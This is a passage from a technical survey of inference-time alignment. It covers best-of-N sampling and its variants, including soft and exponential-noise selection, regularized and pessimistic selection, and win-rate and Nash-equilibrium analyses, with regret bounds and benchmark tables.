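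For scores with a fixed range, the relative error in each response's probability is about $(S-w(y))/N$. This error averages to zero under the tilted policy, so the $1/N$ part of the divergence cancels, leaving a divergence that falls as $1/N^2$. In the table, going from 10 to 100 draws divides the divergence by about 84. The upper bound is correct but not sharp. The two-response calculation offered in support of the converse omits a term of order $1/N$, so its two approximate probabilities don't sum to one.

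The theorem also gives a sufficient condition on $\lambda$. For scores between 0 and 1, the divergence is at most $\varepsilon$ if

$$\lambda \ge \frac{1}{\log(1+4N\varepsilon)}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ nats, this allows $\lambda$ as low as 0.50 with 16 draws and 0.22 with 256. The condition covers the worst distribution of scores, so it is often far too strict. At $\lambda = 0.1$ it requires about 55,000 draws. But if the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, $S$ is only 5, and the theorem itself guarantees the same accuracy with 39 draws.

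Long responses are harder because $S$ can grow exponentially with length. The earlier target, in which each of 100 yes-or-no choices is correct three quarters of the time, has $S = 1.25^{100}$, or about five billion. Selecting at each step avoids this. If the reference policy is right half the time, drawing two options per choice and keeping a correct one if there is one also gives 75% correct, with 200 small draws in total. Verdun and colleagues analyze such step-by-step selection for scores that add up over tokens, but note that it requires calling the reward model at every step.

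### Two settings can trace the frontier

Best-of-N has only one setting, N. Raising it makes rare, high-scoring responses available, but also pushes the policy harder towards whatever ranks highest. In the three-response example, this push moves a lot of probability from A to B, which adds divergence but hardly any reward. Soft best-of-N can use a large N to find C and a moderate $\lambda$ to avoid the divergence that comes from favouring B over A.

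| Procedure | KL divergence from the reference policy | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 0.42 | 0.239 |
| Best-of-6 | 0.76 | 0.311 |
| Soft best-of-16, $\lambda = 0.27$ | 0.42 | 0.316 |

The soft policy's score is within 0.001 of the highest possible at its divergence. Sixteen draws are too few to reproduce the tilted policy with $\lambda = 0.27$, which would return C 47% of the time, while the sampler returns it 34% of the time. But the sampler's output is very close to that of a tilted policy with a higher temperature, which is why its score is still nearly optimal. Measuring the divergence reached is therefore a better way to choose $\lambda$ than setting it to the desired $\beta$.

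Soft selection needs extra draws. Best-of-6 reaches almost the same score with only six, so soft selection is worthwhile here only if keeping the divergence small matters. Its advantage is also smaller for bell-shaped scores and for win rate, where best-of-N is already close to the optimum.

### Smoothing with an imperfect score

A frontier for the proxy reward may be a poor guide to the true reward. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, study soft best-of-N when the two differ, with both expressed as reward quantiles between 0 and 1. Their proof of a KL bound contains a limit on the density ratio that is more useful than the bound itself:

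$$\frac{\pi_{N,\lambda}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le \frac{N}{1+(N-1)e^{-1/\lambda}}.$$

The right side never exceeds $e^{1/\lambda}$, whatever the value of N. With $\lambda = 0.5$, soft best-of-16 makes no response more than 5.3 times as likely as it is under the reference policy, and the bound stays below 7.4 for every N. The average hidden damage is then at most 7.4 times the reference policy's, by the same argument as for quantilizers. The logarithm of the right side bounds the KL divergence from the reference policy, but very loosely. At $\lambda = 1$ and N = 16, the bound is 0.90 nats and the actual value is about 0.04.

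Their second result concerns regret, the shortfall in true reward against a policy that always returns a truly best response. Let $a$ be the reference policy's probability of producing a response with the highest true reward, and $b$ its probability of producing one with the highest proxy reward. The regret is at most

$$\sqrt{\varepsilon_\lambda}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt a}+\frac{1}{\sqrt b}\right) + \sqrt{2\log\left(1+\frac{1/b-1}{N}\right)} + \lambda\log\frac1a.$$

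The middle term is the cost of having only N draws, and the last is the cost of choosing softly. The first comes from the proxy's error, measured by

$$\varepsilon_\lambda = \lambda \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[e^{(r_{\text{true}}-r_{\text{proxy}})^2/\lambda}\right].$$

When $\lambda$ is large, $\varepsilon_\lambda$ is close to the mean squared error. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, it approaches the largest squared error on any response, however rare. Best-of-N has no softening cost, but its bound contains this worst-case error. With many draws, the bound for soft selection is therefore the lower of the two if, for some $\lambda$,

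$$\lambda\log\frac1a \le \left(\sqrt{\varepsilon_0}-\sqrt{\varepsilon_\lambda}\right)\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt a}+\frac{1}{\sqrt b}\right).$$

This condition favours smoothing when the proxy is usually right but badly wrong on a few responses, and best-of-N when the proxy has no errors.

A smaller upper bound on regret doesn't guarantee smaller regret, though, and these bounds are far from the true values. In a numerical example by Aminian and colleagues, rewards are 0 or 1, the proxy is wrong 5% of the time, $a$ and $b$ are both 0.05, and N is 256. The bound for best-of-N is about 9.3 and the best bound for soft selection is about 5.2, but regret can't exceed 1.

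Suppose the true reward equals the proxy quantile, except that the top 1% of responses by proxy score are worthless. An exact calculation then gives best-of-256 an average true reward of 0.08, well below the reference policy's 0.49, because it nearly always selects one of the worthless responses. Soft best-of-256 with $\lambda = 0.1$ gets about 0.81, and so does best-of-9. In this example, smoothing protects against choosing N too large, but choosing a smaller N works as well and needs only 9 draws instead of 256.

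Aminian and colleagues also tested soft selection on a real model. They took prompts from AttaQ, a set of questions designed to provoke harmful answers, and sampled up to 256 answers per prompt from Olmo 2, an open model with one billion parameters. They scored the answers with a strong reward model (ArmoRM, 8 billion parameters) and a weak one (Beaver, 7 billion). GPT-4o's ratings of how harmless the selected answers were stood in for the true reward.

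With the strong reward model, best-of-N kept working as N grew. With the weak one, its harmlessness score fell at large N, and soft selection reduced the fall slightly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the plotted scores for the weak model all lie between about 0.48 and 0.52, while those for the strong model range from about 0.50 to 0.85, so improving the reward model made far more difference than improving the temperature. The paper chose $\lambda$ by grid search and leaves open how to set it without access to the true reward.

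### Exponential noise

Changing the noise distribution changes the implied policy. *ExpBoN* (Liu, Wan and Gündüz, 2026) replaces the Gumbel noise with exponential noise $E_i$, which has mean 1 and is never negative, and returns the candidate with the largest $r(x,y_i)/\lambda + E_i$.

Let $r_{\max}$ be the highest possible score. A candidate's noisy score reaches $r_{\max}/\lambda$ with probability $e^{(r-r_{\max})/\lambda}$, which is exactly the acceptance probability for rejection sampling from the tilted policy. The amount by which it passes that level has the same distribution for every response, so picking the largest among the candidates that pass introduces no bias. If at least one passes, the returned response is an exact draw from the tilted policy. The implied policy is therefore a mixture:

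$$\tilde\pi_{N,\lambda} = (1-\rho^N)\,\pi_\lambda + \rho^N Q, \qquad \rho = 1-\frac1M.$$

Here $M$ is the average number of draws that exact rejection sampling needs, and $Q$ is the distribution of the winner when no candidate passes. ExpBoN is in effect rejection sampling with a budget of $N$ draws, except that it still returns a candidate when none passes. It doesn't need to know $r_{\max}$, because it only has to find the largest noisy score.

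In the three-response example with $\lambda = 0.5$, $M$ is 3.9, and at least one of ten candidates passes 94.7% of the time. ExpBoN returns C with probability 0.186, compared with 0.155 for soft best-of-10 and 0.197 for the tilted policy. The tilted policy's divergence from ExpBoN is 0.00036 nats, about a seventeenth of its divergence from soft best-of-10.

The distance to the tilted policy shrinks geometrically with N, but this guarantee is of little use until N is well above $M$. For the earlier bell-shaped score with a ceiling five standard deviations above the mean, $M$ is about 90 at $\lambda = 1$, so 16 draws produce no passing candidate 84% of the time.

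For any set of candidates and the same $\lambda$, ExpBoN's expected score is at least as high as that of soft best-of-N. But Liu and colleagues warn that if the score is a bad proxy, faster convergence may only mean reaching an over-optimized policy sooner. In their version of the regret bound, the term for finite N becomes $(1-b)^N$ when rewards lie between 0 and 1. With $b = 0.05$ and N = 256, this term is about 0.000002 instead of 0.38, but the terms for proxy error and softening remain.

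Their experiments use ExpBoN to save computation. In guided speculative inference, a small model drafts several candidates for each reasoning step, and the procedure chooses among them using a reward model and a larger model's probabilities for the candidates. The original version chooses by soft best-of-N. With exponential noise, the procedure can evaluate candidates in batches and stop once one passes the ceiling. To guarantee that a ceiling exists, they cap the ratio between the two models' probabilities, which slightly changes the target.

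| Models (draft and larger), 16 candidates per step | Method | Accuracy | Computation per problem, in trillions of operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters | Soft best-of-N | 60.1% | 1,627 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters | ExpBoN | 59.7% | 999 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 and 14 billion parameters | Soft best-of-N | 61.0% | 5,769 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 and 14 billion parameters | ExpBoN | 61.8% | 3,169 |

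The accuracies, averaged over three sets of mathematics and science questions, differ by less than a percentage point in each pair, so matching the tilted policy more closely had no clear effect on answer quality. The saving of 39% to 45% came from skipping evaluations.

### Keeping the maximum but changing the score

Regularized best-of-N still returns the top-scoring candidate, but it first adds a term to the score that favours responses typical of the reference policy. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024) proposed the approach in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, and Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) compared several versions in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*.

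One version penalizes the KL divergence between the reference policy and a policy that always returns $y$. That divergence is $-\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, so the rule picks the candidate with the highest

$$r(x,y) + \beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

This is ordinary best-of-N with a new score, and the same limits on density ratio and divergence apply. But the added term strongly favours short responses, because each extra token lowers a response's probability.

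The proximity version instead subtracts a penalty from each candidate's reward, equal to $\beta$ times the candidate's average distance from all N candidates. The distance is between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. A response that exploits the reward model by being strange is far from the others, so it loses points. When $\beta$ is very large, the reward no longer matters and the rule returns the most typical candidate, which is known as minimum Bayes risk decoding.

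Ichihara and colleagues also allow a random choice among the candidates. For the KL penalty, they cite a proof that the resulting tilted policy is robust, meaning that it maximizes the worst-case expected reward when the proxy may overstate the true reward by any $\Delta$ for which the reference policy's average of $e^{\Delta/\beta}$ is at most 1. But their formula weights each candidate by $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r/\beta}$. The candidates already come from the reference policy, so this counts its probability twice, whereas soft best-of-N counts it once.

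They drew 128 responses per prompt from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, used each of five proxy reward models to select among them, and judged the selected responses with a sixth reward model. The table gives win rates against best-of-N on harmlessness prompts, for the proxies that agreed least and most with the judge on those prompts.

| Method | SHP-Large (rank correlation with the judge 0.09) | RM-Mistral-7B (0.60) |
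|---|---|---|
| One random response | 52.7% | 7.1% |
| Most typical candidate, no reward | 57.4% | 14.8% |
| Proximity term | 62.2% | 49.9% |
| KL term | 46.9% | 47.4% |
| KL term, random choice | 42.3% | 5.5% |
| Length term | 54.8% | 51.6% |

The proximity term helped most where the proxy was nearly useless and even a random response beat best-of-N. It made no difference with the better proxy. Across all three sets of prompts and five proxies, its win rate ranged from 49.0% to 62.2% and was mostly within three points of 50%.

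The KL term did not beat best-of-N in any of the fifteen comparisons. The randomized KL version often did worse than a single random response, probably because the double counting favours short answers even more. The length term, which subtracts $\beta$ divided by the number of tokens, penalizes short answers and matched or beat best-of-N in almost every comparison. Some of the differences between these methods may therefore come from answer length and have little to do with robustness against a faulty score.

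## How good is the chosen response when the reward is only a proxy?

Selection uses only the proxy reward, so errors in that reward limit the quality of the returned response, however many candidates there are. Huang and colleagues worked out this limit for expected true reward and proved that best-of-N can fall well short of it. A 2026 reply measured quality by win rate instead and found best-of-N nearly optimal. Both results are correct because they use different measures of quality and of the proxy's errors.

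### Regret, coverage and reward error

Huang and colleagues fix a prompt and let a selection rule draw N responses from the reference policy. For each response, the rule receives the proxy reward $\hat r(y)$ and the probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, but has no other access to the model or the scores. They judge the rule by its regret, which is how far its average true reward $r^*$ falls short of a comparison policy's.

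The comparison policy $\pi^*$ can be any policy worth matching, such as the reference policy conditioned on a correct answer. The bounds on regret use the reward error $\varepsilon$ and the coverage coefficient $C$:

$$\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[(\hat r(y)-r^*(y))^2\right], \qquad C = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

The coefficient is the mean squared density ratio from earlier, which is $1/p$ for a filter with pass rate $p$ and about N/2 for best-of-N. A high value means poor coverage, because the comparison policy then puts much of its probability on responses that the reference policy rarely produces.

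The two quantities enter the bounds together because of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. For any policy $\pi$ with coefficient $C_\pi$, the average error on that policy's own responses is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|\hat r - r^*| = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,|\hat r - r^*|\right] \le \varepsilon\sqrt{C_\pi}.$$

A proxy that is accurate on typical responses can therefore be much less accurate on the responses that a selective policy returns.

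Huang and colleagues prove that no selection rule can guarantee a regret below $\tfrac14\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$. To see why, suppose that the reference policy's responses fall into 16 equally likely groups and that the proxy gives them all the same score, but one group is better by 0.2. The reward error is $\sqrt{0.2^2/16} = 0.05$, and a policy that returns only the better group has $C = 16$, so $\varepsilon\sqrt C = 0.2$. Because the scores don't show which group is better, a selection rule can do no better than guess, however many responses are drawn. For at least one choice of the better group, its regret is at least about 0.19.

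### Best-of-N uses one setting for two purposes

For rewards between 0 and 1, and once N is somewhat larger than $C$, best-of-N satisfies

$$\text{regret} \lesssim \frac{C\log(1/\varepsilon)}{N} + \varepsilon\sqrt{N},$$

where $\lesssim$ leaves out a constant factor. The term that falls with N covers the risk that none of the draws is as good as a typical response from $\pi^*$. The growing term covers the proxy's errors. Best-of-N makes no response more than N times as likely, so its own coverage coefficient is at most N, and the proxy can mislead it by up to $\varepsilon\sqrt N$ on average.

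A larger $N$ makes good responses available but also moves the policy further into the region where the score is unreliable. Suppose $C = 16$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Ignoring the logarithm and constants, the best-of-N bound is smallest at about $N = 217$, where it equals 0.22, while $\varepsilon\sqrt C$ is 0.04. With a tenth of the reward model error, $\varepsilon\sqrt C$ would fall tenfold, but the smallest best-of-N bound would fall only 4.6-fold because it scales as $\varepsilon^{2/3}$.

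A better proof couldn't remove this gap. Suppose that 1% of responses are worse than the rest by 0.2 but score very slightly higher, which gives a reward error of about 0.02. Best-of-100 returns one of them 63% of the time and loses 0.13 on average, even though a policy that avoids them has a coefficient of only 1.01. For every large N there is a problem of this kind with regret of order $\varepsilon\sqrt N$. With fewer than about $1/\varepsilon$ draws, any selection rule also has regret of order $1/N$ on some problem, because it has too few responses to choose from. Whatever N is, the larger of $1/N$ and $\varepsilon\sqrt N$ is at least $\varepsilon^{2/3}$. The bad problem can be different for each N, so the theorem rules out a better guarantee based only on $C$ and $\varepsilon$, but a particular prompt may still have a good N.

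Best-of-N does better if the comparison policy's density ratio never exceeds some limit $C_\infty$. The chance that the draws contain nothing suitable then shrinks exponentially, and the bound becomes

$$\text{regret} \lesssim e^{-N/C_\infty} + \varepsilon\sqrt N.$$

With N around $C_\infty\log(1/\varepsilon)$, the regret is of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{C_\infty\log(1/\varepsilon)}$. For right-or-wrong answers, the natural comparison policy is a filter that returns only correct ones. Its density ratio is $1/p$ on every response it returns, so $C_\infty = C$, and a well-chosen N is optimal up to the logarithmic factor. With graded rewards, $C_\infty$ can be much larger than $C$. In the earlier example of a bell-shaped score with a ceiling five standard deviations above the mean, the tilted policy with $\beta = 1$ has $C \approx 2.7$ but $C_\infty \approx 90$.

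### InferenceTimePessimism

Huang and colleagues propose an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism that separates the two purposes. Pessimism here means distrusting high scores on responses that the reference policy rarely produces. The target policy maximizes the proxy reward minus a penalty on its own coverage coefficient:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r] - \frac{\beta}{2}\,(C_\pi - 1).$$

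The penalty is $\beta$ times a version of the $\chi^2$ divergence. The solution is

$$\pi^\chi_\beta(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\max\left\{\frac{\hat r(y)-t}{\beta},\,0\right\},$$

where the normalizing constant $t$ makes the probabilities sum to one. This is a filter with a sloping edge. Responses that score below $t$ get no probability, and above $t$ the density ratio rises in a straight line. If the scores are reward quantiles and $\beta = 0.02$, then $t = 0.8$, and the best response becomes ten times as likely. With $\beta = 0.5$ the threshold is zero, and the target is exactly best-of-2.

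The penalty fits this problem because it pays for the proxy's errors on the policy's own responses. Let $C_\chi$ be the target's coefficient. Judging $\pi^*$ by the proxy instead of the true reward changes its average by at most $\varepsilon\sqrt C$. The target maximizes the penalized objective, so its proxy reward is at most $\tfrac\beta2(C-C_\chi)$ below that of $\pi^*$. Returning to the true reward costs at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{C_\chi}$, which is never more than $\tfrac\beta2 C_\chi + \tfrac{\varepsilon^2}{2\beta}$. When we add the three amounts, $C_\chi$ cancels:

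$$\text{regret} \le \varepsilon\sqrt C + \frac{\beta C}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\beta}.$$

Choosing $\beta = \varepsilon/\sqrt C$ gives $2\varepsilon\sqrt C$, which matches, up to a constant, the limit for all selection rules. With $C = 16$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this is 0.08.

To approximate the target, the algorithm first draws N responses and finds the value of $t$ for which the weights $\max\{(\hat r(y_i)-t)/\beta,\,0\}$ average to one. It does this quickly by sorting the scores and dropping the lowest in turn. It then runs rejection sampling on a new batch of up to N responses, accepting each with probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight.

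For the four draws in the running example, with scores 0.31, 0.87, 0.52 and 0.08, and $\beta = 0.1$, the threshold is 0.495. The response that scores 0.87 gets a weight of 3.75, the one that scores 0.52 gets 0.25, and the other two get zero. The largest possible weight, at a score of 1, is 5.05, so in the new batch a response that scores 0.87 is accepted 74% of the time and one that scores 0.52 is accepted 5% of the time.

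InferenceTimePessimism's density ratio is at most about $1/\beta$, so roughly $1/\beta$ draws are enough, apart from a logarithmic factor. The tilted policy can need $e^{1/\beta}$ draws, or about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$. Huang and colleagues also note that on some problems no $\beta$ gives the tilted policy the optimal regret. At the optimal setting in the $C = 16$ example, InferenceTimePessimism needs about 400 draws before the logarithmic factor, compared with 217 for best-of-N, whose bound is weaker.

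More draws don't weaken InferenceTimePessimism's guarantee, because N affects only how closely the output approximates the target. In best-of-N, by contrast, the target moves towards the highest score as N grows. True reward can still fall with N under InferenceTimePessimism if a small N happens to do better than the guarantee, but it can't fall below the guaranteed level. $\beta$ is hard to choose because its best value depends on $C$ and $\varepsilon$, which are usually unknown.

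### Tests on mathematics and science questions

Huang and colleagues compared the methods on GSM8K, on MATH, a harder set of mathematics problems, and on the mathematics and chemistry parts of MMLU, a multiple-choice test. They generated about 20,000 responses per prompt and resampled from this pool. The table gives each method's percentage change in accuracy, with a budget of $2^{13} = 8{,}192$ draws, relative to a single response from Phi-3-Mini, a small open model. The columns are four reward models, from smallest to largest.

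| Test | Method | OASST | Gemma-RM | Llama-RM | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Best-of-N | −5.6 | 4.1 | 12.1 | 13.1 |
| GSM8K | InferenceTimePessimism | 0.9 | 5.6 | 12.0 | 12.4 |
| MMLU | Best-of-N | −5.6 | 7.6 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| MMLU | InferenceTimePessimism | −0.7 | 14.3 | 24.5 | 21.1 |
| MATH | Best-of-N | 3.3 | 15.4 | 41.7 | 21.7 |
| MATH | InferenceTimePessimism | 3.4 | 18.4 | 41.5 | 26.7 |

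Best-of-N and InferenceTimePessimism differ most clearly on GSM8K with OASST, the weakest reward model. Best-of-N gave worse answers than a single draw there, while InferenceTimePessimism did not. With Llama-RM and ArmoRM on GSM8K, best-of-N did as well as InferenceTimePessimism or slightly better. Most other differences are within the reported margins of error, which are about one point for GSM8K and four to six points for the other tests.

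The comparison also favours InferenceTimePessimism, because the table uses the best $\beta$ for each case but a fixed, very large N for best-of-N. A smaller N would probably have closed part of the gap. Huang and colleagues suspect that the differences are small because every answer was either right or wrong, a case where best-of-N should do well in theory. They expect larger differences on tasks such as judging whole proofs, where quality has degrees.

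### Penalizing unfamiliar responses

The $\chi^2$ penalty depends only on density ratios, so it treats all rare responses alike, including those that the reward model scores correctly. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, argue that this makes the method too conservative to benefit fully from extra draws. They keep best-of-N but lower the score of each response that looks unfamiliar:

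$$\hat r(y) - \kappa\,\lVert P(y)-T(y)\rVert^2.$$

Here $T(y)$ is a list of numbers that the reward model computes in one of its intermediate layers, and $P$ is a smaller network trained to predict this list on the base model's ordinary responses, which need no quality labels. A large prediction error suggests that a response is unlike the ones $P$ was trained on. The name "caution" alludes to curiosity, a reinforcement-learning method that rewards an agent for reaching situations it predicts badly.

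They tested the method with Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and OASST, and trained the predictor only on responses to GSM8K's training problems. Each entry below gives the highest accuracy at any N, then the accuracy at N = 512.

| Score used for selection | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Familiarity only | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |
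| Both | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline at large N on GSM8K. On the other two tests, choosing responses by familiarity alone worked better than using the penalty to correct the reward model. This is surprising for BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks that are far from the predictor's training data.

Part of the gain may come from formatting. In one example, the reward model's top choice among 1,000 answers was long, wrong and missing the required final line, and the penalty moved it down to 996th place. Penalizing responses that look unusual would correct such cases even if the predictor had learned nothing about the reward model's errors. But the reward model's features do seem to matter. When Yu and colleagues replaced them with those of a random network, accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512 fell from 81.0% to 74.9% at the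 same penalty weight.

A more accurate predictor did slightly worse, apparently because it could also predict the features of unusual responses. Yu and colleagues prove that caution improves on best-of-N in a simplified model with linear rewards, but they don't prove a general guarantee like the one for InferenceTimePessimism.

### The case for best-of-N under win rate

Ved Sriraman and Adam Block replied to the criticism of best-of-N in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. Block also co-wrote both papers on pessimism. Sriraman and Block object that squared error and expected reward both depend on the size of the scores, while best-of-N uses only their order. For example, doubling every proxy score changes the squared error but not the selected response.

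They measure regret in win rate against the reference policy instead of in expected reward, and they replace the squared error with the pairwise error $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$, the probability that the proxy and true rewards disagree about which of two independent reference responses is better. A tie under only one of the two rewards counts as half a disagreement. The pairwise error is closer to how developers train reward models.

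Their proof gives the following bound for every cap $M$, where $\mathcal E_M$ is the amount of the comparison policy's probability above $M$ times the reference probability, as in truncated rejection sampling:

$$\text{win-rate regret} \le \mathcal{E}_M(\pi^*,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + (M+N)\,\varepsilon_{\text{pw}} + \tfrac12 e^{-N/M}.$$

Large $N$ still does harm, because best-of-$N$ can make responses on which the proxy is wrong up to $N$ times as likely. Suppose the comparison policy returns only responses in the top tenth by true reward, so that $\mathcal E_{10} = 0$, and the pairwise error is 0.001. With $M = 10$, the bound is 0.059 at $N = 40$ and 0.51 at $N = 500$.

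Sriraman and Block also prove that no selection rule can guarantee a win-rate regret of smaller order than $\min_M (M\varepsilon_{\text{pw}} + \mathcal E_M)$, where $M$ is the cap. Best-of-N with a well-chosen N matches this bound up to a logarithmic factor. Its regret is of order $\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}}$, again up to a logarithmic factor, where $C$ is the coverage coefficient. It also uses nearly the fewest draws possible, because any rule needs about $M$ draws to compete with some comparison policies whose density ratios are at most $M$.

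To keep the guarantee as N grows, they use the batch version of the quantilizer described earlier, which returns a random response from the top $N/M$ (rounded up) of N draws. It never makes a response more than $M$ times as likely, whatever N is, so the regret is at most

$$\mathcal{E}_M(\pi^*,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + 2M\varepsilon_{\text{pw}} + \frac1N.$$

In the same example, choosing at random from the best 50 of 500 draws gives a regret of at most 0.022. One still has to choose $M$. Sriraman and Block expect best-of-N to remain the usual method when a decline at large N is not a concern.

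### Why both results hold

Suppose the reference policy's responses come in three kinds:

| Share of responses | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 9.9% | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 1 |

The proxy orders almost every pair correctly, with a pairwise error of only 0.002. Choosing at random from the top tenth by proxy score gives a win rate of 0.94, and best-of-40 gives 0.91, but best-of-8,192 almost always returns one of the worthless responses. The exact $\chi^2$-regularized policy also fails, with a win rate below 0.5 for every $\beta$. Its weights depend on the size of the scores, so any $\beta$ that noticeably raises the probability of the 9.9% group gives far too much to the worthless responses. Sriraman and Block prove that its win-rate regret can exceed that of top-share selection by any factor, even with the best $\beta$.

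In this example, expected true reward can rise by at most 0.009, while $\varepsilon$ is 0.032 and $\varepsilon\sqrt C \approx 0.1$ for a policy that returns only the 9.9% group. The guarantee of Huang and colleagues allows a regret larger than the maximum gain, so it doesn't conflict with the poor win rate.

Conversely, suppose one response in a thousand is a million times as valuable as the rest and the proxy scores it as ordinary. The pairwise error is small, and missing the response barely lowers the win rate, but it loses nearly all the expected reward that a better policy could gain. The lower bound of Huang and colleagues relies on rare responses with large differences in reward, which barely affect win rate. Sriraman and Block themselves prove that a small pairwise error does not bound regret in expected reward when rewards can be arbitrarily large.

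A small squared error doesn't guarantee a small pairwise error either. If most responses have nearly equal true rewards, small random errors in the proxy can put many pairs in the wrong order. The two theories therefore make different assumptions about the reward model, as well as measuring success differently.

When answers are either right or wrong, win rate against the reference policy is one half plus half the gain in accuracy, so the policy with the highest win rate also has the highest accuracy. For graded rewards, the earlier argument of Gui and colleagues applies. They argue that win rate suits quality known only from people's choices, while expected reward suits outcomes whose size matters. For example, win rate counts a loss for deleting a user's files the same as a loss for a clumsy sentence.

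Sriraman and Block extend their bounds to win rates against another policy, such as a stronger model, if that policy makes no response more than $L$ times as likely as the reference policy does. The error terms then grow by a factor of $L$. Two models can assign enormously different probabilities to the same long answer, so $L$ may be too large for the bounds to be useful on common benchmarks that compare a model with a fixed competitor.

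### Preferences that no single score can represent

Win rate as defined so far assumes a true reward that ranks all responses. A group's preferences may not form a ranking, even if each person's do. Suppose three people rank responses A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Any score would contradict at least one of these majorities.

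Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, replace the reward model with a preference model, which estimates the probability $\hat P(y \succ y')$ that people prefer one response to another. They treat selection as a game in which two players each choose a policy and try to produce the preferred response. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by switching to another policy. In the example, the equilibrium policy returns A, B and C with probability one third each, and no other policy beats it more than half the time. The duality gap measures how far a policy is from this ideal:

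$$\text{gap}(\pi) = 2\max_{\pi'} P(\pi' \succ \pi) - 1.$$

The Best-of-Nash algorithm draws N responses, compares every pair using the preference model, and solves a linear program to find the equilibrium among the N. It then samples one response using the equilibrium probabilities. A second algorithm, Nash Mirror Descent, replaces the linear program with repeated small updates that favour responses likely to beat the current policy. It runs faster when N is large and has a guarantee of the same order.

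Let $\varepsilon$ now be the root-mean-square error of the preference model on pairs of reference responses. With enough draws, the gap for Best-of-Nash is at most $3\varepsilon C_{\text{uni}}$, where $C_{\text{uni}}$ is the largest coverage coefficient of any policy. Hosseini and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this order. The bound grows linearly with $C_{\text{uni}}$ instead of with its square root because a comparison involves two responses, and both can be rare under the reference policy.

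The bound is hard to apply to text. A policy that always returns the least likely response has the largest coefficient, so $C_{\text{uni}}$ is one divided by that response's probability. With 100 equally likely responses and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the gap is at most 0.3, and the theorem requires about 3,000 draws. For free-form answers, the bound and the required number of draws are both extremely large.

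The experiments used only 64 draws per prompt from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Another language model compared the responses with reference answers on 100 prompts from each of three datasets. Best-of-Nash raised the win rate from 62.9% to 73.5% on summarization (TLDR), from 44.1% to 68.8% on general helpfulness (HelpSteer2), and from 23.9% to 48.8% on instruction following (UltraFeedback). The lower rates are for a single draw, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from allowing cyclic preferences. Best-of-Nash also needs 2,016 comparisons per prompt at N = 64, while best-of-N needs 64 scores.

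### Learning what to select from labelled examples

All these results take the reward or preference model as given and include its error in the bound. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) ask in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* when a selection rule can be learned from data alone. They assume that every response is either good or bad, that the true reward function belongs to a known class, and that the reference policy produces a good response with probability at least $\gamma$ on every prompt. The training data consist of prompts with $k$ labelled responses each. For a new prompt, the learner must pick a good response from $k$ unlabelled candidates.

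Hanneke and colleagues prove that learning is possible exactly when the class of reward functions has a finite alignment dimension. This dimension is the largest $d$ for which there are $d$ pairs of responses, each with its prompt, such that however one response in each pair is labeled good and the other bad, some reward function in the class matches the labels. The labels for some of these pairs therefore reveal nothing about the others.

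The method learns to tell a good response from a bad one, then compares every pair of candidates and picks the one with the most wins. That response is good if at least one candidate is good and every comparison between a good and a bad candidate is correct. With $B$ bad candidates, each good one then wins at least $B$ times, while a bad one wins at most $B-1$ times. If each candidate is good with probability $\gamma = 0.3$, 18 candidates include a good one more than 99% of the time.

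Selecting a good response can be much easier than learning the whole reward function. Suppose each prompt has two possible responses. The first is always good, and the second is good on an unpredictable set of prompts. No selector can learn whether the second response is good on new prompts, but it doesn't need to. It can return the first response whenever that is among the candidates. Otherwise, all the candidates are the second response, so no other choice would be better.

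A strict form of pessimism, which accepts a response only if it is good under every remaining possibility, fails on a small variation of this problem. Suppose the two responses swap roles on one unknown prompt. On any prompt absent from the training data, either response could then be the only good one, so the strict rule would reject both. The tournament method still works because the alignment dimension is 1.

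The theory doesn't yet cover graded rewards or a true reward outside the assumed class. It also requires several labelled responses per training prompt, whereas preference datasets usually have two. Hanneke and colleagues leave open whether the same dimension determines what can be learned from a single labelled response.

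## When does drawing more samples make the output worse?

The regret bounds for best-of-N allow quality to fall at large N, but they don't show whether it will for a particular model and proxy score. That depends only on the average true reward of responses at each quantile of the score.

### One curve determines the result

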